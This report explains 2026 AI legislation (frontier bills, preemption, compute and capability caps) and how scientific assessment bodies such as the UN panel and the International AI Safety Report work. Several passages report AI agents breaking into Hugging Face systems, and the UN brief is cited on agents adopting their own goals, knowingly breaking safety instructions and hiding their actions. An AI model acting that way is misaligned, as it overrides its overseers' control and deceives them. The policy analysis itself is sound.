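| White House review and accord | Early access for the government; internal controls and outside audits | Unpublished criteria for the review; six signatories to the accord | No fine | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits and independent verification | Tiers based on compute, revenue and spending | July version: up to $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million for defying an emergency order | Revised in November; not law |
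| SAFE AI Act | Meet government standards and pass government tests | Frontier developers | Civil penalties; blocked releases | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before release | Advanced models | No release without approval | Introduced December 3; not law |

For a company with a yearly turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. Daily fines under the July FRONTIER Act could reach $90 million for a violation lasting 90 days.

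Even a fine of $10 million a day may not deter the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine would take only about 5% of it. If a suspended model brought in much of that revenue, ignoring the suspension order might still be profitable. The bill's criminal penalties for wilful violations would therefore matter more than the fine.

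Fines also go to the government rather than to victims. SB 53 lets only the attorney general sue for its penalties, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on ordinary law for compensation. SAFE would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face would then have a more direct claim against OpenAI, without having to show that OpenAI meant its agents to break in.

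The effect of a liability clause depends on its details. If victims still had to prove that the developer was careless, they would need evidence about its safety work, which they might struggle to get. A rule without that requirement would be easier to use, but after a catastrophe the developer would still be unable to pay its victims. The Institute for Security and Technology calls liability the hardest part to pin down in the framework it reviewed, because the framework states it as a single principle and a workable standard still has to be written.

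### Federal law and the states

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Companies often want it so that they can follow one set of rules, but it can remove strong state protections before anything replaces them.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the laws overridden could include all three state laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far but thought it would do more harm than good because it preempted state laws.

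The July FRONTIER Act was narrower. It would have stopped states from adding their own duties on disclosure, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but left them free to regulate AI's users and protect children. The November revision replaced this with a federal floor, which states can exceed. SAFE also sets a floor, and MONITOR doesn't override stronger state laws. But the senators' September draft would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), so it isn't settled whether states will be able to set stricter rules.

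The timing of preemption matters as much as its scope. If a law overrode state rules on the day it passed but its own standards took 18 months to apply, developers would be bound by neither set of rules for those 18 months. Under a three-year preemption like the June draft's, that gap would last half the period. Congress could avoid it by overriding each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect.

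These bills need support from both parties to become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate in January. They would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually required to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins on January 3 will have to be introduced again.

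### Limits on development itself

The rules above mainly control how companies handle models they have built or are building. Limits on development would restrict how quickly models improve or how capable they may become. Supporters worry that AI could soon do most of the work of building better AI, leaving people too little time to notice and fix mistakes.

SAFE would let CAISI limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the inputs companies use to develop frontier models, such as computing power. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The bill leaves CAISI to set the limits, so the restrictions could be very mild or severe.

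Limiting how fast AI capabilities grow would give researchers more time to improve safeguards. Suppose the best models can complete software tasks that take a person one day, and that this length doubles every four months. After a year, they could complete eight-day tasks. If regulators allowed only one doubling a year, reaching that level would take three years. Researchers would have two extra years to improve safeguards, but the limit would not stop the models from advancing past eight-day tasks if the safeguards were still poor.

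Growth in a model's capabilities is also difficult to measure before training has finished, so a developer might discover only afterwards that its model had improved too much. Limits on computing power are easier to apply in advance, but they become weaker as researchers find ways to build more capable models with the same amount of it.

California's SB 27, introduced on December 7, would cap the share of a very large developer's computing power that could go to frontier AI research, starting in April 2027. It would also make the developer wait after finishing a model before using it to automate that research, though the company could sell the model to customers immediately (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*). Lifland and colleagues support the bill because they think it could meaningfully slow AI development, and they have advised one of its co-sponsors. The wait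 is well designed because it slows self-improvement without reducing the company's sales. The cap is easier to get around, since a company limited to 40% could double its research computing if it doubled its total computing to serve more customers.

In November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Unlike a limit on growth, this would stop progress until the safeguards were adequate. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But an agreement among laboratories would not have the force of law, and somebody would have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

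Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each word or part of a word that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*).

If a model gives the next three pieces of text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. This means its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

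Perplexity is attractive because developers can measure it easily and track it during training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. It is also easy to game, because a developer could make a model predict the test text worse while leaving its dangerous skills intact. A limit on perplexity would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model a much better hacker without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

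These objections seem decisive against using perplexity alone, but they are much weaker against limits in general, because officials could combine perplexity with tests of hacking and research ability, and with limits on computing power. A combined limit would be harder to game but would take more staff to enforce, and CAISI is already short of staff.

Other proposals would halt development of some kinds of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders's September bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). California's December package of bills includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

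Supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence have to believe that no future safeguards could make it safe enough, or that future governments could not be trusted to judge whether it was. Evidence that it would be dangerous now is not enough. Supporters of a temporary pause can make a weaker claim, that people would use the extra time well. In either case, other countries would have to accept similar limits or be far enough behind that their progress did not matter. Legislators who choose a pause should say what would end it. A pause with a fixed end date might expire before safeguards are ready, and one that depends on a condition nobody can test could become permanent.

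## What a scientific assessment is and which bodies produce them

Legislators choosing between disclosure, audits and licensing rarely have time to read the research themselves, and a scientific assessment is one way to get it to them. Several bodies now assess AI, and they differ in who picks the experts, how fast they work and whether governments can change the text. These differences affect how useful an assessment is to officials and how far they can trust it.

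### What counts as an assessment

A scientific assessment is an evaluation of existing research, written by appointed experts for people who make decisions. The experts judge which studies deserve the most weight and how firmly the evidence as a whole supports a conclusion, but they do not run new experiments.

Suppose a minister asks whether AI helps novices make biological weapons. Six kinds of document might bear on the question.

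| Document | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Research paper | The results of one new study, such as Hong's laboratory trial with 153 novices |
| Model evaluation | One model's scores on, say, a test of virology knowledge |
| Forecast | The probability of an AI-assisted biological attack by 2030 |
| Scientific assessment | A panel's judgement of what the trials, evaluations and forecasts show together, and how sure it is |
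| Advisory committee's report | A recommendation, such as making companies screen DNA orders |
| Advocacy report | The case for a position the organisation already holds |

Scientific assessors, unlike advocates, are supposed to address studies that contradict their conclusions. This expectation doesn't guarantee that an assessment is unbiased, and an advocacy report can still be accurate. Advisory committees often combine assessment with policy advice. California's 2025 expert report, for example, reviewed evidence and then advised on legislation.

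The Singapore Consensus is harder to classify. It came out of a two-day meeting in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes itself as a scientific consensus on technical research priorities and "not a policy document". The organisers drew on the International AI Safety Report and other lists of research priorities, then revised the draft through several rounds of comments.

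The Singapore Consensus is best described as a research agenda that contains some assessment, such as the estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Its main purpose is to identify what researchers should study next, which is a recommendation aimed mostly at people who fund research. It also makes a policy argument, that better methods are not enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" for developers.

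Government institutes' reports on their own tests are borderline cases for another reason. The first trends report from Britain's AI Security Institute resembles an assessment, but the institute's staff were largely judging evidence they had produced themselves, and few outsiders have enough access to the models to check it. The report is closer to a collection of evaluations. It can be more up to date than an assessment, and assessors can use it as evidence, but it doesn't give ministers an independent opinion on the institute's methods.

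### Relevance, credibility and fair process

*Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), by David Cash and colleagues, links the influence of scientific advice to its salience, credibility and legitimacy. Advice is salient if it bears on a decision somebody has to make. It is credible if its evidence and arguments are scientifically sound. It is legitimate if the people affected think the process was fair and took their views and values seriously. All three qualities depend partly on how the audience sees the advice, so officials may ignore even a scientifically excellent report. The paper also warns that efforts to improve one quality can damage another.

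Suppose a minister must decide by March whether to require tests for biological risk. If the experts rely on published trials, their report will be credible, but it will mostly describe models that are more than a year old. They could make it more relevant by adding companies' unpublished results on newer models, but the companies would have chosen which results to share. Inviting every government to comment would make the process fairer, but the report might arrive after March.

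Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, concluded that no single institution could satisfy all these demands. They proposed that the UN produce a broad report over several years, with governments closely involved, and that independent scientists produce an annual report on advanced AI alone. They warned that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the material on AI's risks without gaining the political support that governments' involvement brings. The UN later created something close to such a process.

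### Informing a decision without making it

Most of these bodies promise to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which means giving evidence that bears on a decision without recommending one. A panel could estimate how many dangerous models a compute threshold would miss, or how many weeks of delay a licensing requirement would cause, but it could not tell a government that the extra safety is worth the delay, because that depends on values as well as evidence. Making recommendations may also lead a government that dislikes them to distrust the panel's science.

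It can be hard to tell evidence from advice. In its July 2026 report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described platforms for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists as "critical", and a UN-based platform as "one promising option". Neither is formally a recommendation, but when a UN body calls a UN platform promising, it is at least leaning towards recommending it.

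A deeper objection is that choosing what to assess is already a policy choice. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) ask why the panel gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk more prominence than the harms of existing systems. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but object that the panel never explained how it chose and ranked its topics. Pouget and colleagues make the related point that narrow reports on advanced AI can frustrate countries whose main worry is missing out on the economic benefits.

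Definitions can raise the same problem. The panel broadly defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that this definition leaves out the people who build and train the systems. He argues that the apparently neutral wording is political because it obscures who is accountable. The wording could matter if legislators copy it into law. But the panel does discuss responsibility elsewhere, reporting that 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector and that private firms therefore make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

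The general objection is right, because evidence alone cannot settle which questions matter most. A panel's answers can still be reliable. For example, experts who study only catastrophic risk can report accurately that the evidence on biological weapons is mixed. The danger is that legislators will spend their limited time on whatever the experts happened to study. A panel can reduce that danger by publishing its reasons for choosing each topic, or by letting governments help choose the questions, as they do for climate change.

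### The climate panel as a model

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the best-known body of this kind. Its 195 member governments agree on each report's outline, and scientists write the report. Outside experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments comment on the second draft and an early version of the summary, and governments comment on the final draft of the summary. The scientists must consider every comment, and they received more than 78,000 on the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change.

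Government delegates then meet the authors to approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Approval requires consensus, so a few countries can hold up a sentence for hours. But the summary must stay consistent with the scientists' full report. Pouget and colleagues estimate that the whole cycle takes five to seven years.

This procedure makes it awkward for governments to dismiss the findings later, because their own delegates approved them. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) describes IPCC assessments as the scientific foundation for the Paris Agreement on climate change. It also lists drawbacks of line-by-line approval, which is slow, brings political negotiation into the summaries, and may let governments influence what the authors emphasise or soften. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic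 predictions for the sake of compromise.

Some of the IPCC's methods would suit AI. Experts could invite written comments on their drafts and publish their replies. They could also leave decisions to others, as the IPCC does and as a UN scientific committee on radiation has done since 1955. That committee assesses the effects of radiation but leaves safety standards to other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which use its findings. Velasco and colleagues think this separation has helped the committee remain neutral and trusted.

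A six-year timetable would be too slow for AI, since a cycle ending in December 2026 would have begun almost two years before the release of ChatGPT. Climate scientists can rely largely on peer-reviewed research and public measurements, but important AI research often appears without peer review, and companies keep much of the newest data private.

Line-by-line approval would also be riskier for AI. Companies in the US and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so those two governments would have a strong motive to block unwelcome sentences about their industries. The IPCC faces the same problem with oil-producing countries, but frontier AI development is far more concentrated than oil production.

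### How the UN panel works

The UN General Assembly set the UN panel's mandate in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote that August. The panel must produce an annual summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, based on existing research, and can issue thematic briefs in between.

The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General held an open call for candidates and recommended a single list for the General Assembly to appoint. The call drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The panel has two American and two Chinese members.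 Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The resolution limits the panel to non-military AI, so the panel cannot assess autonomous weapons, which were part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The panel also treats chemical and biological misuse by militaries as outside its mandate. It can assess a terrorist's use of a model to design a pathogen, but not an army's use of the same model to do so. Governments that want a full picture of the risks from frontier AI will need other sources too.

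Governments have much less control over this panel than over the IPCC. They do not approve its text, though the co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. The UN does not review or approve the findings either, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested letting a separate advisory council review the annual report, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy, but the resolution includes no such step.

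Oweke recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that this independence was contentious. He represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to play a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

The negotiators also set almost no rules for how the panel works. The IPCC's member governments set its rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and decisions, but the UN panel's leaders have to write their own. This lets them work quickly, but outsiders cannot tell whether the panel handled a disagreement fairly unless it publishes its rules. On the day the members were appointed, Britain asked the panel to publish them.

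### Who opposed the panel, and why

In February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote on appointing the AI panel's members. The UN General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Only the US and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Newsday.

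The American representative called the panel and the related Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the expert nominated by Russia. It said his links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, might create a conflict of interest.

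Global Issues' *Putting humans at the centre* (2026) explains that the panel will not set rules or enforce standards. The American objection therefore makes more sense as a worry about influence, since other countries might base laws on the panel's findings, and American companies would have to obey those laws abroad. American opposition could also make the panel's work harder, because most leading developers are American and the resolution gives the panel no power to demand information from them.

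Other critics want an international panel but doubt that this one is independent enough. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what conditions. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated, but the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures.

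Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) made the more serious allegation that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database. If the UN panel did the same, readers could judge such allegations for themselves.

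### The panel's first report and brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on July 1, 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed. The report covers seven areas, including health, the economy, security and human rights, so it includes problems that a report on frontier risks would probably miss. For example, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

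The panel counted more than 40 types of instruments for governing AI, from binding laws to voluntary codes, but found little evidence of how well they work. This gap is one of the most useful findings for legislators considering regulation. The panel therefore cannot tell them whether audits reduce risk more than disclosure does.

Tucker and colleagues also think the panel is inconsistent, because it warns that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models but relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them for its claims about AI's abilities. The panel may have had little choice, since few others can run such tests, but it could have explained how it allowed for the problem.

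The panel's first thematic brief, released on September 21, examined the Hugging Face attack. The panel found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not take that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

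The brief came out two months after OpenAI admitted responsibility, as world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly. To meet that date, the panel released an unedited advance version. Oweke notes that briefs already get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel gave up some credibility to be more relevant, which seems reasonable when the next annual report is not due until 2027, as long as officials treat the brief as provisional.

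The annual reports feed into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and other groups. Participants can discuss cooperation but cannot make binding rules. The first meeting took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, which gave delegates only five days to read the preliminary report. The second is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, as input to a UN review. Governments do not have to approve the wording of the panel's reports, but the Assembly may decide at that review whether the panel continues.

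### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's panel works much more closely with a regulator. The European Commission appointed it on June 1, 2026, under the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). It advises the EU AI Office and national authorities on systemic risks, how to test models and which models should face stricter duties. Rules from the European Commission (2025) limit the panel to 60 experts, who should be independent of every AI provider. The four UN panel members who work for big technology companies would probably not qualify.

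The EU panel can also alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, such as one from a small but dangerous model that falls below the EU's compute threshold. An alert differs from a scientific assessment because the panel uses it to ask a regulator to consider acting on a particular danger. An alert can lead to a decision much sooner than an annual report can, but it also gives companies a stronger reason to pressure the scientists.

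## How the International AI Safety Report is written and organised

The *International AI Safety Report* is older than the UN and EU panels, and governments have much less control over it than over the climate panel's reports. Twenty-nine countries nominate experts to comment on it, but the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, has the final say over its scope, writers and wording. A new edition can be produced this way in about a year, but readers have to put a lot of trust in one person.

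### From the Bletchley summit to the 2026 edition

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, 30 countries agreed to develop a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI. Britain, the host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the work, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Bengio drew inspiration from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change but had far less time. His foreword to the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), describes six months of work, to which 75 experts contributed.

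| Date | Publication | Summit |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Seoul |
| January 2025 | First full edition | Paris |
| October 2025 | First key update, on capabilities and what they mean for risk | None |
| November 2025 | Second key update, on safeguards and risk management | None |
| February 2026 | Second full edition | Delhi |

The second edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Key updates supplement the annual report because AI changes too much in a year for it to keep up. No further update seems to have appeared since February 2026, although the year's most important incidents came later. The second edition uses evidence published before December 2025, so it could not cover the Hugging Face attack. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the attack in its September brief, so an official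 who wants a current picture of loss of control needs to read both the report and the brief.

### Who writes the report and who can change it

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the procedures for producing the report. The Chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, decides what the report will cover, and settles any dispute over the text. These rules applied to the interim report and the first full edition, and are to be reviewed before any later edition. Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 arrangement a little differently, saying that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" under the Chair's leadership but that the Chair has "ultimate responsibility". It isn't clear from this whether the Chair would still have the final say in a disagreement with the writers, as under the 2024 rules.

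More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists commented on early drafts of the sections. The writers then assembled a full draft and sent it to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers used the comments they thought appropriate.

Governments influence the report mainly through its Expert Advisory Panel. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominate a member. Not all the members are independent scientists. The UK government's list includes a Kenyan ministry official, a legal expert who works for an Italian government office, and the chief technology officer of Sony. The panel advises on the text but does not approve it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) says the climate panel is credible partly because governments are deeply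 involved in choosing its experts and scope. Bengio's report loses some of that credibility but gains speed and protection from political bargaining.

Bengio excluded companies from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but he invited them to submit evidence for the full edition because they do much of the research. Eighteen companies and about 30 civil society organisations reviewed the 2026 edition. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but not xAI or the leading Chinese developers. Company reviewers can catch technical mistakes, but they can also press for gentler wording. The 2024 procedures do not require the writers to publish the comments or explain which ones they rejected, so outsiders can't tell how often either happens.

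A secretariat recruits the writers, convenes the panel, collects its comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It also advises the Chair on whom to appoint. In 2026, nine of its staff came from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works. Britain has agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries find the report a permanent home. A public figure for the total cost is hard to find. The British government says that no government or company influenced the content of the 2025 edition. That may well be true, but the writers have to judge evidence that includes the AI Security Institute's test results.

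### Recording dissent

Panel members who still disagree with a near-final draft can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report records two such views, both from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member. He thought the tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would find the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also asked for later editions to cover AI's effects on education, democracy and the flow of information, and considered the neglect of human rights assessments a significant omission. Seoighe described his role as a conduit to Ireland's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), so he may also have been passing on other people's concerns.

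The contents list of the 2026 edition has no section for differing views, though a footnote could still record one. The 2026 edition nonetheless acknowledges that contributors differ on some points, and the interim report stated that its contributors still disagreed "on several questions, minor and major". A panel member may see little benefit in formally objecting when the Chair has already decided against them.

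### The American decision not to back the 2026 edition

The United States has no member on the 2026 panel. Its member in 2024 was Saif Khan of the Commerce Department. Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the US had commented on earlier drafts of the new edition but declined to sign the final version.

The US government does not seem to have given a reason, and the Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked. The administration may have objected to something in the text, but a general retreat from international bodies seems at least as likely an explanation. The US had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January, and voted against appointing the UN panel's members in February.

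The decision probably made little difference to the content, because American academics helped write the report and the largest American developers reviewed the draft. Countries that take part do not endorse the findings by doing so, since the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent any government's views. The loss is mainly political, because a member of Congress who cites the report can no longer point to an American nominee who helped check it.

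### Three chapters and several summaries

The 2026 edition has one chapter for each of three questions.

The first chapter covers what general-purpose AI can do and how that might change by 2030. It includes four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to much faster progress, because the writers did not think any single prediction would be reliable.

The second chapter covers eight risks. Four involve malicious use: scams and other crimes, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Two are malfunctions, namely unreliable systems and loss of control. The last two, disruption to jobs and threats to people's ability to make their own choices, are "systemic" risks, meaning harms from the widespread use of AI. The EU's AI Act uses the same word for the danger of large-scale harm from particular models, so an official who reads both documents could easily misread one.

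The third chapter is about managing these risks. It covers the obstacles, companies' practices, technical safeguards, open-weight models, and ways to make society more resilient when safeguards fail.

Readers can choose how much detail they want. One page lists the main developments since the previous edition, and a three-page executive summary covers the whole report. Each section opens with a box of key findings, followed by several pages of evidence and references. The British government also published the 2025 executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish.

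### How one section turns studies into findings

In its seven pages on cyberattacks, for example, the International AI Safety Report starts with the stages of an attack, from choosing a target to stealing data or destroying systems, and examines whether there is evidence that AI helps with each.

Some of that evidence comes from competitions. In one held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, an AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. Another system came in the top 3% in a hacking contest for high-school students but solved no problems in a professional one. Other evidence comes from real attacks. In November 2025, an AI company reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, while humans made the critical decisions.

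The International AI Safety Report then considers whether AI explains the rise in attacks. It concludes that AI very likely contributed to the rise in phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords or money, because several sources describe criminals using AI for this. It is more cautious about the theft of data and login details. One source reports that ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87% in a year, but the report judges that AI's contribution was limited and probably less important than other causes.

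The resulting key finding is that there is "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their operations, but it remains uncertain whether AI has made attacks more frequent or severe overall. Stating this uncertainty makes readers less likely to assume that AI use caused the rise in the number of attacks.

Under evidence gaps, the report explains why its conclusions are limited. Tests can overstate a model's abilities if its training data included the answers, or understate them if, for example, the model gets stuck on something a human attacker could easily fix. Reports of real attacks rarely show whether AI made the difference. The section ends with a challenge for policymakers: restrictions meant to stop attackers can also hamper defenders.

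The report's summaries omit some details of the evidence. According to the executive summary, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities ordinary software contains, so the test's organisers could calculate a percentage only because they had planted the vulnerabilities themselves. Someone who read only the summary would think the result more impressive than it was.

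### The rule against recommendations

The procedures require the report to be neutral on policy, and the writers keep to this on the most divisive questions. In the cyberattacks section, for example, they do not advise governments on whether to license models or restrict open weights.

The International AI Safety Report does give more general advice. In the same section, it states that policymakers "must therefore strike a careful balance" between helping defenders and limiting the spread of offensive tools. A heading in the executive summary describes layers of safeguards as "more robust risk management". IISD, a sustainable development institute, told its readers that the report "recommends" this approach, which is a natural reading. The interim report went further, invoking the precautionary principle to call for more resources to understand and address the risks.

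None of this commits a government to a particular law, and a report with no practical implications would be of little use to officials. But the rule does not guarantee that the text is neutral between courses of action.

### The narrower scope

The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment. The 2026 edition dropped all four to concentrate on "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

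The change was nearly the opposite of what Seoighe had asked for. People who think debates about AI already pay too little attention to present harms could reasonably see it as a step backwards. A government that relied on this report alone would learn about AI-designed pathogens but find no section on biased hiring software.

Bengio and colleagues reply that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN panel can cover the broader effects. The panel's first report included environmental effects and human rights among its seven areas, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This division of labour also has support among researchers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that many wanted Bengio's report to continue with a focus on advanced AI.

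Dividing the work makes sense, but the International AI Safety Report does not apply its own test consistently. It keeps a section on scams and fake intimate images, although such images do not require a frontier model and the report describes the evidence on harms from AI-generated media as robust. By that standard, it is hard to see why the writers had to remove bias. It would help if they published an explanation of how they chose each topic, especially since they did so after "extensive consultation".

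### Evidence without peer review

The procedures allow sources that have not been through peer review, in which other specialists check a study before a journal publishes it, because the field moves quickly. These sources must be of high quality. The writers mark references from companies with an asterisk.

The cyberattacks section depends heavily on such references. In its table of attack trends, 11 of the 14 sources cited have an asterisk. Security firms sell protection, so they benefit if customers believe that attacks are increasing. AI developers may want to look vigilant or to show that their models are powerful. Even if the writers treated each report with care, they could still end up with a distorted picture, because companies decide which incidents to describe.

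The argument for using these sources is that they are often the best available. For example, the company whose models carried out 80–90% of an intrusion had records of the attack that no academic could have seen. Peer review can take many months, and reviewers usually can't inspect a company's private records, so waiting for it would not necessarily make this evidence more reliable.

I think the International AI Safety Report is right to use company reports, but its asterisk tells readers too little. It shows who published a source but not whether anyone independent has checked it, and unreviewed papers by academics have no mark. In 2024, Bengio said he wanted the next report to be more explicit about how convincing particular studies are. The table on cyberattacks partly does this by separating the observed trend from AI's likely part in it. A short note on whether outsiders had confirmed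 each major finding would help readers more.

### A Chair who campaigns

Bengio is one of the best-known advocates of action on AI risk. On September 23, 2026, he told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" and that companies had no convincing technical solutions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). The published summary of the speech ends with "We must act now."

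A sceptical official might doubt that a Chair with such firm views can judge the evidence impartially, particularly when he chooses the writers and has the final say on their text. The only dissent in the interim report included a complaint about its negative tone, which could mean that the Chair's views affected the writing, or that the evidence was worrying and one reader disliked hearing it.

Bengio's opinions do not appear to have determined the report's content. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* together, both contributed to the 2026 edition, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer. The text is also more restrained than Bengio's speech. On loss of control, the 2026 edition states that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". The comparison is not entirely fair, because Bengio gave the speech after the Hugging Face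 attack, but an activist who wanted to use the report to frighten governments would hardly have approved that sentence. It would be difficult to find a leading AI scientist who has no opinion about the technology's dangers.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, which creates a more practical problem. If both reports reach the same conclusion, officials may treat the second as independent confirmation of the first, although he helped to lead both. A co-chair would not automatically solve this, because the two may share the same concerns. Maria Ressa, who leads the UN panel with him, said at the launch of its July report that the risks of the current trajectory are "too high". Publishing reviewers' comments and the writers' replies would be a better safeguard, because critics could check whether the Chair had overruled good objections.

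## How assessments handle uncertainty, disagreement and rapid change

When experts tell an official that something about AI is uncertain, they may mean that nobody has collected the data, that experts disagree about the existing data, or that the subject is changing faster than researchers can publish. New research can fill a gap in the data, but it may not end a disagreement, and even good research goes out of date when the subject is changing quickly. An official who can't tell these problems apart may wait for evidence that will never settle the question.

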